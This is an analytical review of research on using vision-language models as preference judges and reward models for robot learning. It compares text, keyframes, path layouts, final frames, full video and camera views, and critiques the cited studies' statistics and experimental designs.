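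The visual and temporal measures are both cruder than their names suggest. The visual measure ignores the order of the frames, so a robot that opens a door and then shuts it could score almost the same as one that does the reverse. The temporal measure compares only jerkiness, so if one gripper glides towards the handle and another glides away from it, the difference is close to its minimum, even though the coordinates clearly show which is heading the right way. If ρ is the standard sigmoid, that minimum is 0.5, so even identical trajectories get a temporal difference of 0.5 rather than 0.

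Wang and colleagues apply the rules with probabilistic soft logic, which lets a condition be partly true. The strength of a rule with n conditions is the sum of their values minus (n − 1). Suppose the judgement from keyframes is A, with confidence 0.9 and a visual difference of 0.8, while the judgement from text is B, with confidence 0.7 and a temporal difference of 0.6. The keyframe rule has four conditions. Two of them, that the judgements disagree and that the keyframe judgement is A, are fully true, so each has a value of 1. The rule therefore supports A with strength 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 3 = 0.7. Likewise, the text rule supports B with strength 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.6 − 3 = 0.3. If the rules have equal weight, PRIMT picks A.

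### What each format missed when the robot opened a door

Wang and colleagues use four pairs of trajectories from Door Open to illustrate why both formats are needed. In the two examples described earlier, text revealed the hesitation and keyframes revealed the wrong grasp on the hinge side.

In another pair, neither robot opened the door, so the last frames looked alike. GPT-4o could not choose between the two attempts from keyframes, but when given the coordinates, it preferred the one in which the gripper had moved steadily towards the handle. A label like this could be valuable early in training, when nearly every attempt fails and the reward model needs some sign of progress.

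In the remaining pair, only one robot opened the door. The frames showed this clearly, but GPT-4o rated the two robots equal when it read the numbers. The text includes the position of the door handle, which barely changes if the door stays shut, so the model probably overlooked evidence it had. Wang and colleagues think that similar-looking columns of coordinates misled it. Misread information needs a different remedy from missing information, and adding a line to the text such as "the door moved 2 degrees" might fix the misreading without any pictures.

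### The 200 pairs with human labels

Wang and colleagues tested whether these examples reflect a pattern, using their 200 Button Press pairs with human expert labels. They sorted the pairs into 20 groups by visual difference and measured how often GPT-4o's keyframe labels matched the experts'. They then sorted the pairs again by temporal difference and did the same for the text labels. Accuracy generally rose with visual difference for keyframes and with temporal difference for text.

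The individual points are very noisy. If the groups are equal in size, each has 10 pairs, so at a true accuracy of 75% the 95% margin is about ±27 points. The overall trend is more reliable, because comparing the top 100 pairs with the bottom 100 would have a margin of about ±12 points. The results appear only in charts, so readers can't make that comparison precisely.

Even a reliable trend would support only part of PRIMT's rule for settling conflicts. The rule favours text when the temporal difference is high, which makes sense only if text is more accurate than keyframes on those pairs. The test shows only that text is more accurate on those pairs than on others. Keyframes might do equally well or better on them, and Wang and colleagues don't report both formats' accuracy on the same groups. They also don't report each format's overall accuracy or score the combined labels against the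 experts. PRIMT's only human labels therefore can't show which format agrees more with people, or whether combining them helps.

The paper also doesn't identify the experts, and its ethics checklist reports no research with human subjects, so the labels may have come from the team itself. Nobody has checked whether other people agree with the labels, though they might well, because button pressing is simple to judge.

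### Policies trained on text, keyframes or both

Wang and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated tasks, with five random seeds for each. Three tasks came from Meta-World, three from ManiSkill (which has harder object-handling tasks, such as stacking cubes), and two from the DeepMind Control Suite (where simulated bodies stand or walk). PRIMT beat every other method that took its labels from a model. Its policies came close to those trained on scripted labels and beat them on Sweep Into and peg insertion.

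The researchers gave most of the competing methods PRIMT's inputs and prompt, so RL-VLM-F judged keyframes instead of single images, and RL-SaLLM-F judged the same state text as PRIMT. PrefCLM kept its own set-up. The paper reports how far PRIMT's average final performance exceeded that of the keyframe and text methods, and comparing these margins gives a rough idea of how the two formats differ.

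| Tasks | Keyframes only (RL-VLM-F), relative to PRIMT | State text only (RL-SaLLM-F), relative to PRIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 51% | 76% |
| ManiSkill | 46% | 48% |
| DeepMind Control | 60% | 84% |

Text did better than images on Meta-World and DeepMind Control, and about as well on ManiSkill. However, two other differences between the methods could each explain text's lead. RL-SaLLM-F, unlike RL-VLM-F, also trains on trajectories generated by the language model. RL-VLM-F learns its reward from images, whereas the other methods learn theirs from state readings.

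A simpler way to combine the formats is to put the state text and the keyframes in the same query. The researchers' baseline, PrefMul, does this with GPT-4o, and it performed poorly. They think the model couldn't handle so much mixed input. That may be right, but PrefMul also lacked PRIMT's repeated queries and its methods for creating extra trajectories. They don't report how accurate PrefMul's labels were, so the policies' poor performance is the only evidence that mixing the formats made GPT-4o's judgements worse. A baseline that queried each format separately, with a single vote each, would have been a fairer comparison.

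Wang and colleagues also removed parts of PRIMT one at a time on two tasks, Door Open and picking up household objects. Performance dropped when they removed the repeated queries, and dropped severely when they replaced the rules for combining formats with a simpler rule that always used the more confident label. The second drop is fairly good evidence that the choice of rule matters, since both versions used the same text and keyframes. It also suggests that GPT-4o's confidence is a poor guide to which format is right.

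None of these tests removed only the text or only the keyframes from PRIMT, so they don't show how much using both formats adds over using one. The gains could come mostly from better use of a single format.

PRIMT's extra trajectories account for some of its lead. Before training, a language model writes programs that move the robot in sensible ways, which gives the judge clearer examples to compare with the robot's clumsy early attempts. During training, the language model takes a preferred trajectory and makes one small part worse, for example by adding a delay before a grasp. The reward model then learns that the edited steps made the trajectory worse.

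The researchers used R² to measure how well each learned reward matched the simulator's reward. R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a reward that does no better than a constant average, and negative for one that does worse. When they removed the edited trajectories, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.15 on Door Open and from 0.78 to −2.28 on stacking cubes. The labels still came from text and keyframes, so using both formats was not enough to produce a good reward on these tasks.

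PRIMT's labels were also more accurate than those from RL-VLM-F and from the versions with parts removed, and fewer were undecided. Accuracy was measured against scripted labels, so these scores don't show closer agreement with people. The methods also labelled different pairs of trajectories. When the researchers left out the trajectories written before training, more labels were undecided, which suggests that those trajectories made the comparisons easier.

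On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation with PRIMT lifted a block in 7 of 10 attempts and stacked one in 6 of 10. Policies trained with PrefCLM lifted the block in 4 of 10 attempts and stacked it in 2 of 10. PRIMT's total of 13 successes in 20, against 6 in 20 for PrefCLM, is encouraging, but 20 attempts per method leave a wide margin of error, and this comparison is also between whole systems.

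### Replacing GPT-4o with a smaller model

Wang and colleagues reran PRIMT with GPT-4o-mini on Door Open and a peg-insertion task. The cost fell by 94% and performance by 16 to 26%. The performance of the best competing method on each task dropped more. PRIMT's drop may be smaller because a second format can correct some of the smaller model's mistakes, but the smaller model also wrote the extra trajectories, and the test doesn't separate their effect from that of the second format. It also doesn't show whether the smaller model made more mistakes with numbers or with pictures.

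Tu and colleagues made the same model change with state text alone. On Drawer Open, GPT-4o labelled pairs more accurately than GPT-4o-mini and trained a better policy, at about 20 times the price per token. It also called more pairs equal, which the researchers interpret as caution. Both comparisons use models from 2024. A newer model that reads long columns of numbers more reliably could need the images less, or could handle text and images in one query.

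## Four ways to lay out candidate paths in pictures

The judges described so far mostly compare two finished trajectories. A robot's planner, the program that works out a route before the robot moves, may instead offer several paths and leave the judge to pick one. The researcher must then decide whether to show the judge the candidates together or one at a time. In March 2026, Wu and colleagues compared four layouts and got the best result from one of the simplest, which draws every path on a single image. With this layout, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open VLM with 72 billion parameters, picked the right path in 71.4% of 126 navigation problems. No independent users chose between the paths, so the score measures how well the model matched paths to the researchers' own descriptions.

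### Matching a path to a preference

Each problem combines several candidate paths through a simulated home with one stated preference. The preference may concern distance from an object, such as keeping away from a window, or the style of the path, such as taking a curved route. For example, a robot crossing a living room might have three candidate paths that run beside the window and a fourth that runs along the opposite wall. If the preference is to keep away from the window, the fourth path is correct.

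The answers are easy to mark because only one candidate fits each description, but real requests are often less clear. Someone who asks a robot to keep away from the window may still prefer a path that passes two metres from it over a long detour through the kitchen. The test can't show how a VLM would handle that trade-off.

| Layout | What the VLM gets | Result on the navigation problems |
|---|---|---|
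| All paths together | One image with the paths drawn as coloured dots | Best, at 71.4% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Separate scoring | One image per path, each scored on its own | Worse than all paths together |
| Image and description | One image plus a generated description of the scene | No better than the image alone |
| Gallery | Screenshots arranged in one picture | Barely better than chance |

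GPT-4o scored lower than Qwen with the best layout, where the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

The scene description probably failed to help because a phrase such as "a living room with a sofa and a window" repeats what the image already shows and leaves out how close each path comes to the window. Text can help a great deal when it supplies measurements. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as Evaluators in Path Planning* (Aghzal, Yue and colleagues, 2024) asked VLMs to choose between two paths through a maze. GPT-4o was right 66.5% of the time from two-dimensional images, 86.0% when the prompt also listed measurements such as length and distance from the walls, and 89.4% from the measurements alone. The reference answers came from the same measurements, so the text gave the model most of the solution.

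### Why separate scores do worse

Wu and colleagues think separate scoring did worse because the scores don't share a scale. A VLM might give one path 7 out of 10 and a slightly worse path 8 because its scoring was more lenient in the second query.

Suppose the best path deserves one point more than each of its rivals, and every score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. With two candidates, the best path gets the higher score 76% of the time. With four, it gets the highest score only 55% of the time, because any of its three rivals may have an error in its favour. If the VLM sees all the paths in one query, any tendency to score too high in that query applies to all of them.

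A judge shown one path at a time also can't identify "the curved one", because that can depend on how curved the other paths are.

There is cleaner evidence from outside robotics that comparing items works better than scoring them separately. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had the same VLM, Qwen3-VL 8B, judge AI-generated pictures and videos both ways and measured its agreement with people's choices. Comparing two items directly raised agreement from 58.3% to 83.7% on one set of edited images, but only from 57.0% to 61.5% on one set of videos. Comparison helped consistently across their tests, but the gain varied so much that it gives little idea of what to expect for robot paths.

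Ties may explain part of the difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored text answers separately from 0 to 100, and 67% of pairs received identical scores. Scores can also bunch together. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found that VLMs often gave about 3 out of 5 to answers that people had given 1, and marked good answers down. Bunching alone doesn't change the order, but it narrows the gaps between scores, so random errors can reverse the order more easily. The VLMs in that study weren't especially good at ranking either, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.46 with people's scores.

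A model that sees the candidates together can still be biased by their order. Aghzal and colleagues showed GPT-4o two paths in each query, with each path in its own image. GPT-4o picked the second path in 772 of 1,050 pairs, although the second path was correct in only 520. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4o picked the new second path in 792 pairs. Drawing all the paths on one image removes the image order, but the model might favour a particular colour instead.

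The dots' appearance could also matter. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) changed the size, shape, colour and label position of markers drawn on images, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy varied by up to 13%. Changing a marker from red to blue reordered a ranking of models. Qwen's lead over GPT-4o in the navigation test may therefore depend partly on how the researchers drew the paths.

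### How much detail each path gets

Wu and colleagues blame the gallery's poor result on the small size of its frames. VLMs divide an image into tokens, patches that the language part of the model processes much as it does words. More tokens preserve more detail but cost more to process. For Qwen2.5-VL, *VTCBench* (2025) gives this formula:

number of tokens = width × height / 784

Each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels takes 1,024 tokens. If the researcher sets a limit below 1,024 tokens, the software shrinks the image before passing it to the model.

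Wu and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by limiting images to between 200 and 800 tokens, and accuracy fell roughly linearly as the limit decreased. A square image is about 792 pixels wide at 800 tokens and 396 at 200. Two paths 20 pixels apart in the larger image are therefore only 10 pixels apart in the smaller one, well within the width of a single token. Accuracy showed no sign of levelling off by 800 tokens, so larger images might have done better still.

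A gallery shrinks its frames much further. If twelve screenshots share 800 tokens, each gets about 67, a third of what the single image had at the lowest limit. To separate the effects of layout and resolution, a test would have to either give each screenshot as many tokens as the single image (9,600 for all twelve) or shrink the single image to 67 tokens and see whether it did better than the gallery.

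Other research also suggests that the number of tokens itself matters. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) varied only the number of image tokens, keeping the source images and model size fixed. Accuracy rose with more tokens on several general tests of image understanding. However, a limit that suits one model may not suit another. Qwen3-VL uses larger patches, so the 896-pixel image takes 784 tokens instead of 1,024. The InternVL models cut images into tiles, and their token counts change much less with image size.

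Some models don't let the researcher choose the image resolution. According to *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to the same size, so each of four stills in one picture gets a quarter of the pixels. Even so, four stills beat a plain final frame with that model in the later *MotIF* results, presumably because they showed movement. Extra stills add less in the home navigation problems, because a line of dots already shows the whole route. A judge can tell whether that route keeps away from a window without seeing the robot at each point along it.

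The single shared image was more accurate than separate scoring in this test and also used fewer tokens. At 800 tokens per image, scoring four paths separately takes 3,200 image tokens and repeats the instructions four times, while the shared image takes 800 tokens and one query.

### Distance from objects and the shape of the path

On the navigation problems, the VLMs handled preferences about distance from objects better than preferences about path style. Wu and colleagues also tested 432 problems in which a robot arm moved objects, and GPT-4o overtook Qwen on path style in these, scoring 69.5%. The better model therefore depends on both the task and the type of preference, which an overall score does not show.

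The researchers compared the four layouts only on navigation, so the best layout for a robot arm remains unknown. A wheeled robot stays on the floor, so each floor pixel corresponds to one place in the room, and a line of dots shows exactly where the robot goes. An arm moves through the air, so a path drawn on the image doesn't show depth, and a second camera view might help much more than it would for navigation.

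Aghzal and colleagues found the opposite pattern for distance and shape in the maze study. They made their paths with a planner that grows a tree of random branches from the start until one reaches the goal. They ran it 30 times in each maze and kept the pairs of paths that differed most on seven measurements, such as length, sharp turns and clearance (the distance to the nearest wall). For each pair, they asked GPT-4o which path had the lower value on the measurement. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right for flat images and three-dimensional views. The last column comes from extra pairs with much larger differences.

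| Measurement | Flat image | Three-dimensional view | Flat image, largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest clearance | 46% | 46% | 86% |
| Average clearance | 53% | 55% | 73% |
| Path length | 58% | 70% | 94% |
| Total turning | 74% | 72% | 90% |
| Number of sharp turns | 76% | 73% | 60% |
| Sharpest angle | 71% | 70% | 94% |

In the main test, GPT-4o judged turns fairly well but did no better than chance on clearance. The size of the differences between paths may explain the apparent conflict with the home navigation results. In the mazes, average clearances differed by about one grid unit or less, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose sharply when the differences were larger. In a home, one path may pass close to the window while another crosses the far side of the room. A preference about distance can therefore be easy or hard to judge, depending on which paths the planner produces.

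Sharp turns are an exception, since accuracy fell as the difference grew. Aghzal and colleagues suspect that paths with many turns forced GPT-4o to count, which VLMs do badly. Changing the view helped only with path length, where the three-dimensional picture added 12 points.

GPT-4o also made a systematic error by favouring the shorter path in a scenario where a firefighting robot needed a longer one to search more of a building. If a planner relied on GPT-4o's choices, the robot would keep leaving parts of the building unsearched.

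### Fine-tuning on 98 problems

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on 98 problems and tested them on another 28. Accuracy rose by 10 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL reached 75%, slightly above the 71.4% the largest version achieved without fine-tuning. On 28 problems, that difference would amount to one right answer. The margin of error on the 75% is about 16 points either way, so the test can't show that the small tuned model is better than the large one.

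The large gains are more convincing, since a gain of 57 points means 16 more right answers out of 28. If no tuned model scored above 75%, the model that gained 57 points started at 18% or lower, about what guessing among four paths would give. Part of its gain may have come from learning how to read the dots or phrase an answer, and 98 examples could plausibly be enough for that.

More training data doesn't guarantee such gains. Aghzal and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7b on 13,500 pairs of maze paths, and its accuracy from images stayed at about 52%. When they trained it with the measurements written as text, its accuracy reached 96%. The model learned which measurements mattered in each scenario but couldn't read them from the images. Its image encoder, the part that turns pictures into tokens, gave nearly the same output for different paths.

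### Candidate paths on real pavements

*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) used the shared-image layout outdoors with newer models. The researchers drew up to 18 numbered paths on a delivery robot's camera view and asked a VLM to choose one. They then measured the average distance between matching points on the chosen path and the path a human operator had actually driven. This compares the VLM's choice with a person's behaviour, but it counts passing a planter on the left as an error if the operator went right.

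In difficult scenes such as junctions and encounters with pedestrians, the planner's first choice was on average 1.64 metres from the operator's path. Gemini 3 Flash reduced this to 1.16 metres, Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 1.20 and GPT-5 Mini to 1.47. The closest available candidate was 0.39 metres away, so even the best VLM closed only about 38% of the gap between the planner's choice and that candidate. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the planner, at 2.27 metres. In routine scenes, VLM selection also did worse than the planner.

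Peng and colleagues varied what went into the query, though they did not test separate images or galleries. Results improved as the number of paths rose from 6 to 18, then levelled off. Part of that improvement could come from having better paths to choose from. Adding one or two earlier camera frames made the choices slightly worse. Listing the planner's scores did too, because the VLM tended to follow them.

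Wu and colleagues trained no policy and did not connect their VLMs to a moving robot. Peng and colleagues ran the robot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite choosing paths over a mobile connection, which delayed its answers by about 1.5 to 3 seconds. On five routes, a person had to take control 3.49 times per 100 metres when the planner worked alone. When the robot followed the VLM's latest choice until the next one arrived, the rate rose to 8.15 because each choice was already out of date.

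The best version kept asking for new choices and used them to adjust the planner's preferences among its current paths. It favoured paths similar to the VLM's choice and gave older answers less weight, using the formula

weight = exp(−age / τ)

where τ is typically 3 to 5 seconds. With τ at 4 seconds, an answer 2 seconds old keeps 61% of its influence. This version needed 0.87 takeovers per 100 metres. Both versions used the same VLM and the same kind of picture, so the difference came from how the robot used the answers.

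## The final frame against the whole video

A researcher can show the judge the last camera frame of a robot's attempt, a few frames or the full recording. In *Robometer*, a model trained to compare robot videos picked the better attempt in 82.5% of pairs on average. GPT-5-mini, which saw only the last frame of each attempt, picked it in 55.5%. Much of that gap probably comes from the first model's training. Studies that keep the model fixed suggest that a few frames usually work better than the last one alone, but that extra frames or a badly placed camera can make a judge worse. These studies mostly compare judges with success checks, the order of frames in successful recordings, or labels from the team that ran the robot, so they provide little evidence about agreement with independent people.

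### What the last frame leaves out

If the task is to shut a drawer and how the robot does it doesn't matter, the last frame is enough. But if the robot tilts an opaque cup while carrying it to a shelf and spills half the water off the edge of the table, the last frame shows the same upright cup as it would after a careful trip. A judge would need to see the tilt, unless the puddle was in view at the end.

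A video judge can miss the spill too, because it rarely receives every frame. Robometer compares two recordings using eight evenly spaced frames from each. If these include the first and last frames of a 28-second recording, they are four seconds apart, so a one-second spill has about a one in four chance of appearing in one of them.

Robometer can also score a single recording as it unfolds, always including the current frame. A test of this used 100 attempts by a robot arm, 70 of which failed. Half the failures were lasting mistakes such as drops and spills, and in the rest the robot stalled or stopped early. Averaged over seven tasks, Robometer flagged 77% of the failures and correctly passed 70% of the successes. GPT-5-mini passed every success but flagged only 20% of the failures.

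### How Robometer compares two videos

Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM. Its input is the instruction, the frames of the first video, the frames of the second and, at the end, an added marker. The model's internal representation of the marker can depend on everything before it. A small network called the preference head turns that representation into a probability that the first video is better. The penalty for a wrong prediction is the same as in Bradley-Terry training.

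Robometer can compare videos together, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model has to score each one separately first. The researchers trained a version of Robometer that scored videos separately, and its Kendall correlation on new recordings was 0.33, compared with 0.64 for the joint version. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, the joint version ordered about 82% of pairs correctly and the separate version about 66%. Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage when a VLM saw all the candidate paths together.

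Two other heads predict how far the task has progressed at each frame and whether the robot has finished. These need only one video, so they can supply rewards while a policy trains.

The training data contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Nobody compared the videos by hand. The researchers created preference labels in three ways:

- **Different outcomes.** A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task, or the attempt with more progress wins.
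- **Different tasks.** The video that matches the instruction beats one of a robot doing something else.
- **Rewinding.** A clip played forwards beats the same clip with some or all of it played backwards.

Training a model on video, even with rewound clips, doesn't guarantee that it uses the middle of the video. Every rewound clip ends at an earlier stage than its forward version, so a model could often pick the right one from the last frame alone.

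### The comparison with GPT-5-mini

The test used recordings from the University of Southern California (USC), MIT and the University of Texas at Dallas (UTD), none of which were in the training data. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini the final frames with a prompt based on RL-VLM-F and asked for a one-line answer of 0, 1 or −1. Robometer used its preference head on the videos. The table shows accuracy in percent.

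| Test set | Different quality: GPT-5-mini, last frame | Different quality: Robometer, video | Different task: GPT-5-mini, last frame | Different task: Robometer, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC Franka | 52.1 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| USC Koch | 54.4 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| USC Trossen | 66.7 | 76.2 | 64.0 | 99.0 |
| USC xArm | 48.6 | 88.9 | 73.3 | 98.2 |
| MIT Franka | 54.4 | 85.4 | 55.3 | 98.4 |
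| UTD SO-101 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 55.5 | 82.5 | 65.1 | 97.6 |

The paper gives Robometer's advantage as 27.0% on pairs that differ in quality and 32.4% on pairs that differ in task. Both figures are percentage points, since the relative improvement is about 50% in each case.

The quality labels (failed, suboptimal or successful) come from the labs that recorded the attempts. The labs deliberately collected several attempts at each level, and the paper describes no separate raters. The pairs that differ in task instead test whether the judge can tell which video matches the instruction. People would rarely find this hard, and Robometer's training included the same kind of question.

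The researchers report sampling 500 pairs per test set, but the USC Franka set can't supply that many different pairs. It has 24 recordings of four tasks, apparently two at each quality level, which allows only 48 pairs that share a task and differ in quality. The two scores for that set match 25 and 36 right answers out of 48, and the higher one has a margin of error of about 12 points. GPT-5-mini's six scores on different tasks are all possible with 150 pairs, and some are impossible with 500. The individual rows are therefore less precise than the reported sample size implies, but Robometer's lead is too large and consistent for this to overturn it.

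The undecided answers could matter more. GPT-5-mini was allowed to answer −1 if undecided, and the paper doesn't explain how those replies affected accuracy. If they counted as wrong and made up a fifth of all replies, an accuracy of 55.5% over all pairs would be 69% on the pairs GPT-5-mini decided.

Even with perfect counting, much of the gap could come from Robometer's training on robot comparisons rather than from the video. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress had a Kendall correlation of 0.31. Adding preference training and failed attempts raised it to 0.64 with the same base model and the same eight frames. These correlations correspond to ordering roughly 66% and 82% of pairs correctly.

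The paper also includes a rough test of GPT-5-mini with more frames. It uses GVL, a method from *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) that shuffles a video's frames and asks the model how far the task has progressed in each. Ranking attempts by these estimates gave an average Kendall correlation of 0.20, equivalent to about 60% of pairs in the right order. That is only slightly better than 55.5%, so seeing more of the video doesn't seem to have made GPT-5-mini a good judge. The comparison is loose because GVL rates each video separately and shuffles its frames.

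GPT-5-mini does better on some other questions about robots. On RoboRewardBench, where a judge scores each recording from 1 to 5, it was off by an average of 0.69 points, compared with 0.75 for a version of Robometer trained only on data from RoboReward, a competing reward model. The low scores in the table therefore can't be explained by a general inability to judge robots.

The researchers do not report results for Robometer with only the last frame, or for GPT-5-mini comparing two sets of eight frames in their original order. These two runs would have helped to isolate the effect of the format. The researchers varied the training pairs, the penalties and the base model, but kept the number of frames at eight.

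### Changing only the frames

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) comes closest to a fair test. The researchers used Qwen3-VL-8B to judge whether a robot had succeeded, yes or no, and trained policies on the answers. They gave the model five evenly spaced frames, the full video or only the final frame. Five frames led to the best policies. This is good evidence that the final frame can be too little and the full video too much, at least for this model. But the researchers measured how well the policies performed, so the result doesn't show which format gave the most accurate answers.

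Earlier frames may help even when only the outcome matters. One of the study's prompts, for covering a pot, defines success by the lid's position in the final frame. Seeing the pot uncovered first could make it easier to recognise the lid or notice that it has moved.

*WorldGym* (2025) also compared success judgements from part of a video and from all of it. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time on one set of simulated tasks and 71% on another when it saw only the first and last frames. The researchers report significantly higher accuracy with the entire video, but they present this as a lesson in tuning prompts, so the wording may have changed as well. The videos were so blurry that the later prompt included an instruction not to worry about identifying specific objects. Extra frames could be especially useful with poor pictures, because an object that is unrecognisable in one frame may be clearer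 in another.

In the GVL study, the correlation between a VLM's progress estimates and the true order of the frames was −0.08 when it saw one frame at a time, compared with 0.74 when it saw the frames together. As with separately scored paths, the single-frame estimates may have had no common scale. A final frame may still be useful in a paired comparison, where the judge can compare it with the other robot's.

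Showing a judge more of the past can make its rewards less effective. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini supplied rewards for ten simple Meta-World tasks. Policies succeeded more often when the models were given images of the current and previous moments than when they were also given the first moment. The researchers suspect that the extra images drew attention away from the change that mattered. This test used far more capable models than the one with Qwen3-VL-8B, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

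*Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) compared two versions of a model that estimates task progress in Ego4D, a collection of videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint. One version read the entire video so far, and the other read a short snippet together with its own notes on what had happened before. Both had the same training, but the version that read everything fell further behind as the videos grew longer. It also took longer to answer, while the response time of the version with notes stayed constant.

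Frames can also be too far apart. *SARM* (2025), which trains a reward model for long tasks, tested gaps of 15, 30 and 60 frames between stills. The 60-frame gap, which is two seconds, made the model worse, and the paper suggests this was because it skipped important stages. Robometer's eight stills are more than two seconds apart in any recording longer than 14 seconds. The two models work differently, so the same limit may not apply, but testing Robometer with 16 or 32 frames would be worthwhile.

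### When the model reads the clock

In a successful recording, later frames usually show more progress. A model given eight frames in order can therefore answer 1/8, 2/8, 3/8 and so on without using the images. Those answers would correlate perfectly with time, and many studies use that correlation to test quality. The model could give the same answers for a recording in which the robot drops a cup halfway through.

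GVL shuffles the frames because the VLM tended to predict steadily rising progress when it saw them in order, however good or bad the attempt was. Its estimates then correlated more strongly with time, but they could no longer be used to separate successes from failures.

Trained models can learn the same shortcut. *RynnValue* (2026) shuffled frames during training and sampled them at random times. Its model's average Kendall correlation for ranking attempts was 0.704, but this fell to 0.159 without shuffling and to 0.207 with evenly spaced frames. If there were no ties, the first drop would mean ordering about 58% of pairs correctly instead of about 85%. Few changes of input format have had such a large effect with the model held fixed, although this one applied to training as well as the final query.

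Robometer keeps its frames in order and relies partly on rewound clips to break the link between a frame's position and its progress. Removing the rewound clips lowered its Kendall correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, a larger drop than from removing either of the other kinds of training pair. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) builds on Robometer and trains on clips that run backwards, freeze, or step back and resume. On reversed clips, an untrained baseline had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.53, while one trained on these altered clips reached 0.85 to 0.89. The correct answers in this test came from frame positions in the original demonstrations, and nobody rated the clips.

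A model can do well on ordinary recordings and still miss a setback. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tested several reward models on both. Robometer's progress estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with time, but its F1 score for detecting falling progress was only 0.21. RoboReward's scores were 0.81 and 0.07. The F1 score is far more relevant for a robot that spills water or knocks over what it has just stacked. A high correlation on successful demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a video judge will detect what a last-frame judge misses.

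Shuffling frames removes the order of events, which is part of what video adds. *RoboChrono* (2026) asked models what happened in real robot recordings, not which behaviour was better. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy at recognising the current action by 8.9 points and cut the score for locating an action in time from 30.4 to 12.1, but raised accuracy at matching frames by 10.4 points. Showing only the current frame lowered accuracy at recognising the current action by 22.5 points but barely affected predictions of the next action. Those predictions hardly changed even without any images, so the models were probably guessing from what usually comes next in such a task.

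The frame order that scores better on a benchmark may not train the better policy. *ARS* (2026) used a VLM's progress estimates to select short stretches of robot recordings for a policy to imitate. Keeping the frames in order worked better than shuffling them on a benchmark of videos with mismatched instructions. But with ordered frames, the model's estimates showed no change in progress for 95% of the stretches, the system kept only 3.6% of them, and the policy never succeeded. With shuffled frames, the system kept 14.8%, and the policy succeeded 34.1% of the time. Part of this difference may come from having four times as much training data. Even with shuffled frames, selecting stretches gave no advantage over imitating all the recordings.

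### Which camera the judge sees through

More frames can't help if the camera misses the important moment. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* scored models on the same moments with and without the view that showed the decisive event. Hiding that view lowered nearly every model's score. Robometer's average F1 across the possible answers fell from 0.58 to 0.53, and RynnValue's fell from 0.57 to 0.45. When no camera showed the task at all, most of the models that judge pairs of images still reported progress. None of the tested systems had a way to report that it lacked evidence. The −1 option in RL-VLM-F doesn't quite serve this purpose, since it means that the model sees no difference, which could be true even when the view is clear.

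Studies disagree about whether the wrist camera, which is mounted near the gripper, helps or hurts.

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SOLE-R1* | Outside view, wrist view or both, for GPT-5 and Gemini | Outside view alone trained the best policies |
| *RoboWorld* (2026) | Wrist view added for GPT-4o when judging success | Judging became worse |
| *ROVER* (2025) | Wrist view or fixed outside views | Wrist view gave the best progress estimates |
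| *MVR* (2026) | Wrist view added to the video reward on ten Meta-World tasks | Average success about the same, 51% against 54% |
| *AnyviewMeter* | Either view alone, or the average of both | Correlation rose from about 0.85 to 0.87 |

The explanations are compatible. In *SOLE-R1*, the gripper often filled or blocked the wrist camera's view. In *ROVER*, the object or the gripper was probably out of the fixed cameras' view at times. *RoboWorld* differs because a neural network generated the videos, and the wrist views contained more visual errors. In *MVR*, the wrist camera helped on tasks that depend on close contact, such as unplugging a peg, but was slightly harmful on some tasks that need only broad arm movements.

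The lens may also matter. Robometer used wrist videos from one dataset for training because they were wide-angle, but left out those from another because they often didn't show the object. A result for one robot's wrist camera may therefore not hold for another with a narrower view.

### Do better video judges train better policies?

Robometer compares policies trained with its rewards to policies trained with RoboReward, not to policies trained with the last-frame baseline. Both reward models judge video, so the results measure the quality of the reward, not the effect of the format. The rewards also came from Robometer's progress and success heads, while the comparison with GPT-5-mini tested Robometer's preference head.

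On a real robot arm, the starting policy put a bowl on a table in 20% of attempts. About 45 minutes of training with Robometer raised this to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a harder task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward didn't improve it. With 20 test attempts per policy, the difference between Robometer and RoboReward on the bowl task is only just larger than chance would plausibly produce, but the difference on the corn task is convincing. During training on the bowl task, Robometer never wrongly reported success, while RoboReward did so 45 times, often because the robot had moved the wrong object.

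A smaller experiment links the reward's accuracy to the policy more directly. The researchers trained three versions of Robometer on simulated data, all with the same video format, and used each to train policies on two new tasks. The version that ranked attempts best also trained policies fastest.

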